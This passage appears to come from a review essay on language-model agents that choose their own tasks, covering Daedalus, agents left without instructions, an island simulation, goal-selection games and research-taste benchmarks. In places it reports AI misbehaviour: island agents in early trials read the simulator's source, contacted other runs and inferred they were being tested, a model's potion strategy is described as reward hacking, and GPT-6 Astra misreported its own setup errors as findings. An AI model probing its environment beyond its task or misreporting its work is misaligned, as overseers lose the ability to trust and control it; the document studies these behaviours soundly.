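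### Daedalus: practising in order to remember

An agent can also learn from its own invented tasks without changing its weights. In *Daedalus*, Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents practise in an unfamiliar software environment and write down advice for later use. One agent, the explorer, invents a task and completes it to make sure it is possible. A second agent, the solver, then attempts it, and a language model judges the result.

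When the solver fails, another agent writes advice based on the attempt, and the solver tries again with that advice. Daedalus keeps the advice once the solver has succeeded three times in a row. If the task is too easy (the solver never fails) or too hard (it fails eight times), the explorer can revise the task up to five times. At the end, a language model merges all the accepted advice into one text.

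Three successes in a row is a weaker test of the advice than it sounds, because the solver can start again after each of its first seven failures. If the solver gets a task right half the time and the advice makes no difference, its chance of three straight successes is one in eight. But after its first failure, it has about a 61% chance of getting three in a row before its eighth. For a task it gets right a quarter of the time, that 61% falls to about 10%. The test therefore works much better for tasks that the solver rarely completes without help.

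The advice was still useful overall. It raised the average success rate from 44.3% to 60.2% on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve everyday apps, from 57.5% to 67.5% on customer-service tasks, and from 31.7% to 36.0% on business tasks. Edy and colleagues also tested what happened on AppWorld as they added the main parts of the system:

| How the system built its memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
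| No memory | 44.3% |
| One long exploration | 35.7% |
| Many explorations | 38.7% |
| Attempts at invented tasks | 54.5% |
| The same, with advice tested on repeated attempts | 59.0% |
| The full system | 60.2% |

Advice based only on exploration made the agent worse. Most of the benefit came from attempting the tasks, which exposed mistakes that were apparently missing from the explorer's own notes. The full system also surveys the environment before it starts and decides how to spread its tasks across different areas. This planning reduced the need for revisions. Together with notes on task design, it nearly halved the cost of building the memory.

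More practice eventually stopped helping. Five sessions, each built around one invented task, produced more than half of the improvement the agent showed after 90. When the researchers continued one run to 140 sessions, the success rate fell to about 54%, even though the memory kept growing. They found that when there was more advice to merge, the merging step misstated when some of it applied, so the decline doesn't seem to come from a shortage of tasks. The survey lets Daedalus choose how to distribute its tasks without a person's help, but the apps still determine which tasks are possible.

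Edy and colleagues also tested whether retrieving relevant advice worked better than giving the agent all of it at the start. The agent succeeded 60.2% of the time with all the advice and 54.3% of the time with five pieces retrieved at each step by similarity of meaning. The latter was not significantly different from the 51.7% success rate with five random pieces. The researchers suggest that useful advice often doesn't resemble the step it would help with, so a search by similarity misses it.

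## What do language-model agents do when nobody gives them a task?

Language-model agents without a task behave very differently across experiments. Some start engineering projects, some write philosophy about themselves, and many read a few files and then stop. The systems described so far had a built-in step that produced or selected goals, such as IMAGINE's word-swapping rule or a prompt to come up with a new problem. Several researchers have since left out that step or kept only an instruction to choose something.

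### Projects, self-experiments and philosophy

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models of the time, three times each. Szeider told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and whatever the agent wrote at the end of one cycle became a note to itself for the next. The agent could store and search memories and message a human operator, but it had no other tools, so it couldn't run any code it wrote.

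Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Model | Built a project | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One of the o3 projects began with ants, which mark good routes with a scent called a pheromone. While studying how ant-inspired algorithms fail, the agent proposed adding a "negative pheromone" that would repel, by analogy with penalties in reinforcement learning. It wrote out the algorithm, worked through a small mathematical example, and coded a program to test the idea in a simulated grid. It couldn't run the program, so it traced the steps by hand and found four bugs. The agent had reached a complete task by association, from ants to algorithms to penalties. Szeider calls the algorithm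 novel but doesn't report comparing it with earlier ones.

The self-experiments were simpler. In one, a Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator about predictability. It read its notes first instead, so the prediction failed. It then planned a new test in which it would predict only the type of action.

In the philosophical runs, agents also moved between topics by association, but there was less to stop them from following a bad one. An Opus agent went from the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about identity, to a simple computer simulation of living cells, and then to Gödel's theorems about the limits of mathematical proof. When the operator questioned that last connection, the agent admitted to a "tendency toward aesthetic rather than rigorous connections".

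The pattern depended strongly on the model. If each run had been equally likely to show any of the three patterns, at least three of the six models would each show the same pattern in all three of their runs only about one time in 50. But Szeider defined the patterns after seeing the runs. The settings also left little or no randomness in the models' word choices, so three similar runs from one model are weaker evidence of a stable habit. Low randomness can't fully explain the consistency, though, because Grok 4 showed all three patterns with its randomness set to zero.

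Szeider thinks the models' training most plausibly explains what they did. The setting probably contributed too, because an agent with only a memory and someone to talk to has few subjects available besides itself.

### Calculators and prime checkers

A month later, *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) tested a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights. The agent proposed its own tasks, solved them by writing and running code, and kept notes in files. Its instructions encouraged it to be curious and explore the files around it.

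Over many runs without a user, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter and a palindrome checker. It also wrote several programs that test for perfect numbers and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute this to such tasks being common in the training data. They didn't search the data to confirm this, but the programs are typical exercises in beginners' programming courses.

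The agent solved these tasks well but often chose the same one again because its notes had gaps. Sometimes it didn't record that it had done a task, and sometimes it recorded the result without the task. The tasks were most varied when it stored the task, the action and the outcome together. It also adjusted its choices when a user asked for something more novel, but the effect didn't last long because it didn't save the request.

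Memory helped this agent mainly by showing it what to avoid, much as a record of past questions helped R-Diverse. Its ideas apparently came from the model's weights. But this was one small model, which had probably never been trained to propose tasks, so the results are weak evidence about larger ones.

### Thirteen agents on an island

The bowling agent was one of 13 that Cloos and colleagues ran for 30 hours each, using Claude Opus 4.7. The 110-metre island has eleven flat-topped platforms, twelve cubes, a ring, and a rock that produces new cubes when it hits something hard enough. The tallest platform is a 20-metre column called the Spire.

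An agent receives a text list of the objects on the island and their positions. It has six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. Each hourly reset also returns the island to its starting state, so only the agent's files carry over, including one for events and one for knowledge and techniques.

The researchers added the resets because agents without them became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The agents may therefore not have kept themselves busy for 30 hours without the resets. The researchers also had to isolate each agent, because agents in early trials had read the island's source code, found other runs and begun to interact with them, and worked out that they were in an experiment.

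The agents built towers and stairs, climbed platforms, drew pictures with cubes, played versions of sports and tested the island's physics. Eight of the 13 reached the top of the Spire, one in hour 2 and another in hour 30. Four built a tower at least ten cubes high. Some agents also rested, answering each request to continue with a single full stop.

Many of the tasks had rules that nothing on the island required. Agent 1 surrounded a structure with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Agent 13 set out to put a cube on each of the eleven platforms in one session, which it called the "Grand Slam". Agent 10 laid out the cubes as a clock face and, at 16:00 real time, stood in the four o'clock position as the hour hand.

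Agent 10 also found that one of its tests of success was wrong. It was trying to juggle two cubes by throwing them straight up, catching them and throwing them again. Its program reported ten perfect cycles, and the agent built a monument to celebrate. It then tried for 50 cycles, which the program reported as complete in 2.4 seconds, less than the roughly 2.6 seconds a single throw took to go up and come down. The agent realised that the program had been grabbing each cube again almost as soon as it let go. It withdrew the record, added a wait between cycles, and eventually completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

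The goal stayed the same, and only the test changed. If the agent had looked only at the number of successes, it would have kept believing it could juggle.

### What the agents learned

Cloos and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything in the 30 hours by giving each agent four assigned goals, with one hour and a fresh island for each goal. They compared these agents with 13 agents that used the same model but had empty memory files.

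| Goal | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

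The original twelve cubes are enough for only two five-cube towers, so an agent must discover what the rock does to build more. One inexperienced agent discovered this during the test. It had built two towers and declared that this was the maximum, but it kept exploring and fetched the rock. It noticed a new cube nearby, threw the rock to confirm the effect, and went on to build five towers.

The comparison shows that experience on the island helped, but not that choosing one's own tasks is a good way to gain that experience. Testing that would require a third group that spent 30 hours on assigned exercises. Tower height may not have improved because an hour is long enough to learn to stack cubes.

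Because the model's weights never changed, the groups differed only in their files. The researchers therefore deleted particular knowledge from the files of three experienced agents and tested each version five times on every goal. When they removed everything in agent 2's files about making cubes with the rock, the agent built two towers on average instead of six, and its other scores stayed the same.

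Agent 7 built taller towers after one of its notes was deleted. It had wrongly written that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them into position instead. The same kind of mistake may explain why two experienced agents managed towers of only four cubes, shorter than any inexperienced agent's.

Accurate knowledge could also hurt performance. Agent 1 knew how to throw a cube onto the Spire from the ground. After this knowledge was deleted, the agent needed 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to make its first successful throw. But when climbing was allowed, it got more objects onto the Spire without the knowledge than with it, apparently because it went back to carrying and placing them, which is slower but more reliable.

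Agent 12 had the most damaging false belief. In its first hour, it measured its jump height as only about two centimetres, recorded this as verified, called climbing a dead end and advised itself not to waste time on it. Other agents climbed the platforms by jumping, but agent 12 never stood on one, either in its 30 hours or in the later tests. This error led it to rule out goals that required climbing, and its own advice discouraged it from finding the mistake.

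### A throw the designers didn't know about

Six of the 13 agents discovered that a cube goes much higher if they throw it while jumping. Cloos and colleagues had hidden the rock's ability to make cubes so that the agents could discover it, but the researchers didn't know about the throwing technique. The coding assistant they used to write the simulator had added a rule they never asked for.

Agent 1 found it in hour 6. It had already established that its strongest standing throw reached a height of 19.55 metres, just short of the top of the Spire. It predicted that a throw during a jump would reach about 26 metres, but the cube reached 32.24. It checked how high it held the cube during a jump, but that didn't explain the difference. It then guessed that the cube was picking up some of the agent's upward speed.

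The agent could test the guess by throwing the cube on the way down from a jump. If the extra height came only from releasing the cube higher up, this throw should still go higher than one from standing. If the cube took on the body's motion, the fall should weaken the throw. The agent tried it, and the cube reached only 16.27 metres.

The simulator's code shows that the agent was right. The velocity of a thrown object is

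$$\vec v_{\text{object}} = s\,\hat d + 6\,\hat y + 0.35\,\vec v_{\text{body}},$$

where $s$ is the chosen speed (at most 10), $\hat d$ is the direction of the throw and $\hat y$ points straight up. A full-strength upward throw from standing therefore starts at 16 metres per second. If the body is rising at 10 metres per second, the throw starts at 19.5 and climbs about half as far again from the point of release. If the body is falling at that speed, it starts at 12.5 and climbs about 40% less far.

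The agent never measured the 0.35, and it sometimes drew conclusions too quickly. When it compared release times, it called the earliest one it had tried "OPTIMAL" without testing any earlier ones. Cloos and colleagues chose this episode as a good example. Elsewhere, an agent decided that the ring flew farther because its shape was aerodynamic, although the simulator doesn't model air.

Agent 1 saved the rule it had discovered to its knowledge file and, after the next reset, tested whether the gain from jumping would simply add to the gain from starting on a high platform. It built a platform, predicted that the cube would reach about 54 metres, and measured 62.03. The new question started from a stored rule, and the result showed that the agent's understanding was still incomplete.

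No agent found the technique in the 26 runs with two other Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. But those runs lasted only ten hours, and only three of the Opus agents had found it within that time.

### Association or exclusion?

Agent 12, which believed it couldn't climb, spent most of its time drawing on the ground. Cloos and colleagues report that it drew a figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, usually with the twelve cubes and the ring. On waking, it read the list of what it had already made and chose something that wasn't on it. In hour 13, it noticed that it had never made a five-pointed star. It made a heart in hour 14 and a flower in hour 16, after finding no flower on the list.

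The agent used its memory more to rule out shapes it had already drawn than to find new ones by association. Infinitely many shapes were missing from the list, including meaningless arrangements of twelve cubes, but the agent kept choosing things that people like to draw, such as a crown, a butterfly and a Christmas tree. The candidates presumably came from the model's weights, and the list then filtered them. A program that suggested common shapes and crossed off the used ones could have produced much the same sequence.

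The agent chose its last two figures differently, to go with one it had already drawn. In hour 29, it made a sailboat as "a nautical companion to the anchor" from hour 22, and in hour 30 it added a fish as the third piece of the set. The stored anchor apparently led the agent to a related item. Perhaps the agent turned to a theme because it was running out of obvious shapes, though two examples are too few to tell.

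The agent probably got some of its subjects from the ring as well. It used the ring as the centre of a flower, the jewel in a crown, the round head of a musical note and a bubble beside the fish. Some subjects also came from accidents. In hour 9, the agent planned a trail of six cubes towards a mountain but managed to place only two, so it put the ring at one end and called the result a comet.

An agent's explanation of a choice may not describe what caused it. The model might have thought of the sailboat some other way and noticed the connection with the anchor afterwards. Researchers could test this by deleting the anchor from copies of the agent's files and comparing how often the agent draws something nautical with and without it. Cloos and colleagues used deletions to test techniques, but didn't report using them to test where ideas came from.

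Agent 1's experiment with the high platform is better evidence for association than the sailboat, which an agent could have chosen in any session. The experiment tested whether the effect of the mid-jump throw added to the height of a platform, and an agent with no stored record of the throw couldn't have come up with that test.

### Other prompts and other models

The researchers also ran five Claude agents with a much shorter system prompt and without the file that called the agent curious and easily bored. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Five runs are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but the file evidently wasn't necessary for the behaviour.

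The agents still received other encouragement. Whenever one stopped, the software sent it the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do". The template for the knowledge file also included a suggestion to record hypotheses and what would confirm or refute them, which may have prompted some of the experiments. It is a separate question whether goals that arise under such prompts are the agent's own.

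Changing the model made a much clearer difference. Cloos and colleagues ran five agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, all with the full prompt. Only one of the GPT agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded drawing on the ground. Only one of the ten agents recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT agents spent more time resting or working on their files. Each model ran in its own company's coding assistant, so the assistants may account for part of the difference.

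The GPT agents did invent some odd tasks. The software opens each session with the word "Begin", and one agent climbed one landmark after another, said "Begin" at each, and waited to see whether anything happened. When it ran out of places, it said the word while holding the ring, then while holding a cube. In four sessions, the same agent tried to produce more than 50 cubes to see if the round number would trigger something.

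The following month, Kozachek and Srivastava's *Read and Ignore* (2026) reported far less activity. They gave ten models, most of them older or smaller than Opus 4.7, folders of records from invented public services, such as a city dividing up a budget or a hospital planning its staffing. The records contained unfinished business, including reviews awaiting a decision. The prompts were open-ended, such as "Do what you want."

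In 80.3% of 1,800 runs, the agent wrote no file and continued until it reached the 50-turn limit or ran out of time. It mostly read the records, often the same ones repeatedly. Only 18.7% of runs produced a file or a self-chosen task, which was not clearly different from the 16.0% in an empty folder. When explicitly asked for a summary, the agent produced something in 86.0% of runs.

Results again varied more between models than between prompts. Gemma-3-12B never produced anything. Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of its runs, but in about half of its runs it wrote only filler. In 32.4% of all open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one. Leaving a hospital's records alone could also be sensible, but the agents gave that reason in only 0.8% of runs.

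We can't compare these rates directly with the island. The files changed only when the agent edited them, the runs were short, and no memory carried over between runs. Claude Sonnet 4, which Szeider also tested, shows how much the setting can matter. In Szeider's experiment, a loop restarted it after every cycle, and it spent all three of its runs on self-experiments or philosophy. In the public-service folders, it produced a file or chose a task in 32.2% of runs. Kozachek and Srivastava were also looking for useful work on the records, which would not include an essay about the agent's own nature.

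### Familiar themes and new facts

Bowling, clocks and constellations are all familiar from human culture, so the island agents could have been only repeating what they had read. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples can't explain everything, because the agents were in a world they hadn't seen before and learned things there that improved their later performance.

This is good evidence that the agents were not merely copying. They could not have learned from their training data how to climb this Spire, or that this simulator passes on 35% of a body's velocity. The deletions also show that the agents relied on what they had written down, at least for the techniques tested.

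A sceptic can still argue, more modestly, that the agents applied familiar kinds of activity to unfamiliar objects. The evidence about techniques doesn't rule this out, because an agent can learn a new way to throw while playing only games that come from human culture. Even the experiments fit this description. The model had surely read that a thrown object keeps the thrower's motion, and that you can test an idea by looking for a case where it might fail. It still had to find out whether thrown objects behaved that way on the island.

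The two sides are mostly talking about different things, since the new knowledge was about the island and the themes came largely from people. Tasks such as agent 1's platform experiment have a familiar form, but their content depends on facts the agent discovered itself. By the tests described earlier, these tasks are good candidates for new combinations but weak candidates for new kinds of part.

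Evidence about how varied the activities were also depends on language models' judgments. Claude Opus 4.7, the model that ran the agents, labelled their activities from a fixed list. The list has headings for towers, bowling and constellations but none for walking around saying "Begin", so the labels may understate how varied the less typical agents' activities were. A separate search for play, also by a language model, didn't use those headings and still found fewer episodes in the other models' runs, with about 22 per run for Kimi and 15 for GPT, compared with about 38 for Claude Opus 4.7.

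Models can disagree badly when they act as judges. When Szeider asked the six models to rate how much inner experience the agents seemed to have, the same run could score anywhere from 1 to 9 out of 10. Deciding whether an agent built a tower is much easier, and the scores on the four assigned goals are counts and times, which don't depend on such judgments. But the search for play looked for "make-believe" and "a meaningfully transformed form", which are closer to matters of opinion.

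Testing the agents in an unfamiliar world could help separate tasks they invented from tasks they picked up from their training text. The island has blocks, a ball-like rock and a hoop, which easily suggest games people already play. Researchers could instead use objects and physical rules with no everyday counterpart, then ask people who haven't seen the prompts to name the human activity closest to each task. If the agents still drew hearts and went bowling, that would favour the sceptic.

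## How well do models choose which goals are worth pursuing?

Language models have become good at choosing how to pursue a goal they are given, but there is much less evidence that they choose good goals. A model can easily propose more tasks than anyone could attempt, so something has to select among them. Task generators such as OMNI-EPIC already leave part of that selection to a language model, on the assumption that it has learned from human writing what people find interesting.

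### A game with six potions

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 175 people in an alchemy game. Making each of the six potions requires choosing either two or four ingredients in the right order. After 12 practice rounds with assigned potions, players have 144 rounds in which they can choose any potion and try a recipe. They are told only whether each attempt worked.

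In a surprise test, the player then has to make each of the six potions four times, plus two new ones whose recipes can be worked out from the others. Human players got no extra money or course credit for learning recipes, so they did most of their learning for its own sake.

Five models each played a text version 50 times. One of them, Centaur, is a model that other researchers had trained on psychology experiments to predict what people do. The researchers measured the variety of a player's goals by their entropy,

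$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of free rounds spent on potion $i$. The entropy is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often.

| Player | Repeated the previous goal | Goal entropy | Success in free rounds | Success in the test | Success on new potions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 1.67 | 40% | 64% | 15% |
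| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 1.51 | 70% | 99% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 0.12 | 87% | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0.12 | 7% | 16% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 0.20 | 68% | 19% | 10% |
| Centaur | 35% | 1.41 | 26% | 17% | 4% |

People's entropy of 1.67 matches that of a player who divides the rounds equally among about 5.3 potions. The equivalent for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 1.1 potions.

GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked and kept using it. It therefore succeeded more than twice as often as people in the free rounds but about a third as often in the test. Its median test score was 17%, which is what a player would get by knowing one recipe out of six. An autotelic agent that chose its goals by learning progress would have moved on to another potion.

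Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive but rarely succeeded. In all 50 runs, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. When the researchers kept the structure of the game but replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, its success rate in the free rounds rose from 7% to 45%, though it still repeated its previous goal 96% of the time.

Of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most similar to people, and it learned more recipes than they did. But its test scores hardly varied between runs, while people's varied a great deal. Each model differed more from the person most like it than people typically differed from one another.

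Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's pattern as reward hacking, meaning it exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. That seems a little harsh, because the instructions introduced a game about creating potions and said nothing about learning all the recipes, and GPT-5 did create potions. People may also have suspected that a psychology experiment would end with a test. The results show what these models tend to do when nobody states a purpose, and the models might well have learned all six recipes if asked.

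### Reasoning, role-play and a newer model

GPT-5 had played with its reasoning set to the minimum, so the researchers prompted three of the models to think through each choice step by step. In a separate version, they told the models to act like the university students in the original experiment.

| Model | Prompt | Repeated the previous goal | Goal entropy | Success in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
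| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Step by step | 30% | 1.70 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Act as a student | 33% | 1.56 | 98% |
| GPT-5 | Step by step | 98% | 0.04 | 32% |
| GPT-5 | Act as a student | 95% | 0.08 | 23% |
| Qwen3 32B | Step by step | 69% | 0.73 | 38% |
| Qwen3 32B | Act as a student | 94% | 0.20 | 20% |

Reasoning made Qwen's goals more varied, but only to the equivalent of about two potions, and it made GPT-5 slightly more repetitive. When Gemini acted as a student, it cycled through all six potions about ten times per game, compared with about twice for people.

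The text format doesn't seem to explain the differences. When a newer model, GPT-5.4, played a rebuilt version of the online game that people had played, it repeated its previous goal 84% of the time, had a goal entropy of 0.30 and scored 18% in the test. Unlike GPT-5, it often repeated recipes that had already failed. It may have had difficulty using a website, so this result helps check one possible explanation but isn't a clean measure of the model's preferences. All these models are also old by late-2026 standards, and Gemini's results show that a language model doesn't have to get stuck on one goal.

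Choosing goals well includes knowing when to abandon one. Molinaro and colleagues also used a fishing game in which the player fills a net with one kind of animal and loses that progress by switching to another. The offers change, so switching is sometimes worth the loss. People stuck with their choice for too long, and GPT-5 did so for even longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only ten of its 40 runs, and only once in each. Centaur switched too soon. Gemini filled about as many nets as people did, 39.0 on average compared with 38.6, but it might have seen the human data in training, because they were public.

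### Things to do in a living room

The potion game offers only six goals. Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, gave people and GPT-4o much more freedom. They asked 176 people to imagine being in a room with 25 or 32 ordinary objects and to come up with at least three ways to pass the time, each with a goal and a scoring system. GPT-4o did the same exercise twice, once with only the instructions and once with a participant's psychological profile, including personal values and thinking style.

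With the profiles, 74% of GPT-4o's tasks were mental or artistic, such as making music or writing. Relaxation and household activities made up 32% of people's tasks but only 5% of GPT-4o's. When the room contained another person, 58% of people's tasks involved more than one player, as in pillow fights and guessing games, compared with 24% of GPT-4o's.

Giving GPT-4o written descriptions of people's values didn't make it choose tasks as those people did. People who valued openness to change came up with tasks that others rated as more novel and more fun, but GPT-4o didn't reproduce this pattern.

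Yet raters who didn't know the source found GPT-4o's tasks more novel and more fun than people's. The comparison may have favoured the model, because the raters saw all 575 human tasks but only the first one that GPT-4o wrote for each profile. Rating tasks one at a time also doesn't penalise a model for repeatedly suggesting music. And the raters only read the tasks, while someone with a free afternoon may not choose to do a task that sounds novel and fun.

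Lu and colleagues blame the model's lack of a body and of its own motives. They also raise the possibility that its developers trained it to give answers that people rate highly. Such training would favour tasks that sound impressive over resting or cleaning. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only one model, from 2024.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

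How a research idea sounds can also differ from how it turns out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and to review, blind, ideas from both experts and a model. The reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel than the experts'.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had people carry out the ideas. Forty-three researchers each spent more than 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper about it. When reviewers scored the finished work, scores fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the model's earlier lead disappeared. The results describe older models, but the method is still important because judges who only read proposals may reward novel ideas that wouldn't hold up when carried out.

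### Choosing the next experiment

Doing research well takes judgment about which problems to choose and how to design and interpret experiments. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring research taste in language models, calls these "strategic taste" and "tactical taste". The best evidence on current models is about tactical taste.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives models eight problems from AI research, each with a score to improve. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent writes the program, runs it and reports the result, so the Researcher's coding skill doesn't matter. The Researcher then decides what to try next. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor or 120 hours have passed.

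Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, after paid time to read up on the field. At least two attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. The compute multiplier compares how much processor time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{expert's processor time}}{\text{model's processor time}}.$$

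If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. The results are geometric means, so a model that is twice as efficient on one problem and half as efficient on another has an overall multiplier of 1.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was probably more efficient than the best expert attempts, but possibly not by much. Claude Fable 5.1 had the lower multiplier of the two models that refused to work on one of the problems, at about 1.7, with an interval that extends below 1.

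Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Newer models mainly reach good results sooner, while the results themselves have improved less.

Jaffe and Sherburn include the choice of interesting problems in their definition of research taste, but they set the problems in TasteVal in advance. They also picked problems that give quick feedback and are easy to check.

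Agents do worse when they have to commit to one step. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real biology laboratories and asked agents what the lab should do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the lab actually decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Nagarajan and colleagues similarly found that a model can store the relevant facts without connecting them.

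The lab's decision may not have been the only good one, and another biologist might also have chosen differently. Still, the low scores are a reason not to assume that Opus 5.5's advantage in TasteVal carries over to slower, messier experiments.

### Choosing the question

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested both levels of judgment at once. They had 19 models propose studies of cause and effect in American politics, each with a question and a way to answer it. Human and AI graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of a highly cited paper by James Snyder, a leading political economist. The human graders were doctoral candidates who didn't know Snyder's work well.

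The graders preferred GPT-4's research design to Snyder's only 9% of the time. But from January 2026, almost all the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced designs that beat those in Snyder's published work. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which some accident of law or history lets researchers separate cause from coincidence. Their research questions mostly didn't improve as much, and graders still found them substantially less valuable than Snyder's.

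This is the most direct evidence that models design studies better than they choose questions, but the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. They could all prefer Snyder's questions overall and still disagree about particular pairs. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a question partly because a person asked it, or that question quality may not mean much in a field like politics. If so, models have no clear standard for choosing questions.

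The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because Snyder's highly cited papers were the ones from a long career whose questions turned out to matter to other researchers. Later readers had not selected the models' proposals in this way.

Researchers at Anthropic found similar disagreement when they built TASTE (2026), a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers' first preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. The team estimated that people would agree with the final labels, which were produced after discussion and filtering, 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those labels 60% of the time at its highest level of reasoning and 48% at its lowest. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score at least 60% about one time in 25, so this is weak evidence that the model can tell which proposal experts would prefer.

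### Good directions, weak follow-through

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports almost the reverse of what Hall and Myers found. Models could come up with promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

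These results can be compatible, because "promising" is a lower standard than better than a leading scholar's best questions. TasteVal also gives the Researcher a competent coding agent to work out the details of each experiment, whereas at Epoch AI, Astra had to get those details right itself.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that preference would be a poor critic of its own ideas in Gwern's daydreaming loop.

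An agent given a good question may still not know what would count as progress. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two trials in which agents received the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both. Two trials are a small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may be strict in judging someone else's answer. But people chose the questions, so a poor choice of problem can't explain the failure. Owen and Bye also gave their models the goal, and the best attempt still fell far short of the human method.

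### Why a good tactician may choose poor problems

A task is worth attempting if $pV > C$, where $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ is the value of succeeding and $C$ is the effort required. This rule helps explain how all these results can hold. When someone else sets the problem, $V is the same whichever route the model takes, so the model only has to find a route with high $p$ and low $C$. In TasteVal, every experiment also returns a score that helps the model improve its estimates of $p$ and $C$.

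To choose between problems, the model has to estimate $V$ as well. Suppose one problem has a 50% chance of success and another 5%, and both take the same effort. The second is the better choice if solving it is worth more than ten times as much. Experiments on the two problems may not reveal that ratio, because it depends on what other people know, need and will later build on. It may take years to become clear, and experts disagree about it in the meantime.

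This also makes the choice of problems harder to train. Developers can reward a model for raising a score within a few hours, but a reward for good questions would have to come from people's opinions or from the questions' eventual effects. A model rewarded based on opinions might learn to write ideas that merely sound good, as GPT-4o may have done with its living-room games.

In the two trials with unpublished papers, the question was fixed, but the agents had no score to measure whether a result brought them closer to a good answer. They had to decide which partial results mattered, which is a smaller version of choosing a problem.

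### An agent that wrote its own research questions

Some systems now choose their own research questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave a standard coding agent an instruction document and two written procedures, one for formulating a question and one for peer review.

The agent looks for a question by starting from recent technologies and branching out into problems in other fields. This is close to task invention by association, since a technology leads the agent to a problem it might help with. The agent then checks its candidate questions for known kinds of failure and gets criticism from a different model. After the agent does the study and writes the paper, a reviewer model from another family reruns the work from its records, and the agent revises the paper.

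Fujimura reports that all five runs did their calculations on a laptop, received no research input from people, and produced a revised paper whose results could be recomputed. AI reviewers who read only the papers judged them to be at or near the level of a workshop, where researchers often present smaller or less finished work than at a main conference.

People still supplied a good deal before the runs began. Fujimura wrote the procedure for moving from technologies to problems, listed the failures to avoid, and, after 13 development runs, chose the general area, a new technology applied to a problem in society. When the one or two sentences that set this area changed, the topics of the agent's questions and papers also shifted substantially.

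The agent chose the particular question, but a person had already narrowed down the kind of question worth asking. The reviews don't show how well the agent chose, because a careful study of a minor question can still make a respectable workshop paper. A better test would give specialists the agent's questions alone, mixed with questions from people working in the same area, and ask which they would spend a year on. Researchers would then have to study a random selection of the questions, since the specialists' first impressions might be wrong too.

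## Are the goals the system's own if people wrote its drives and prompts?

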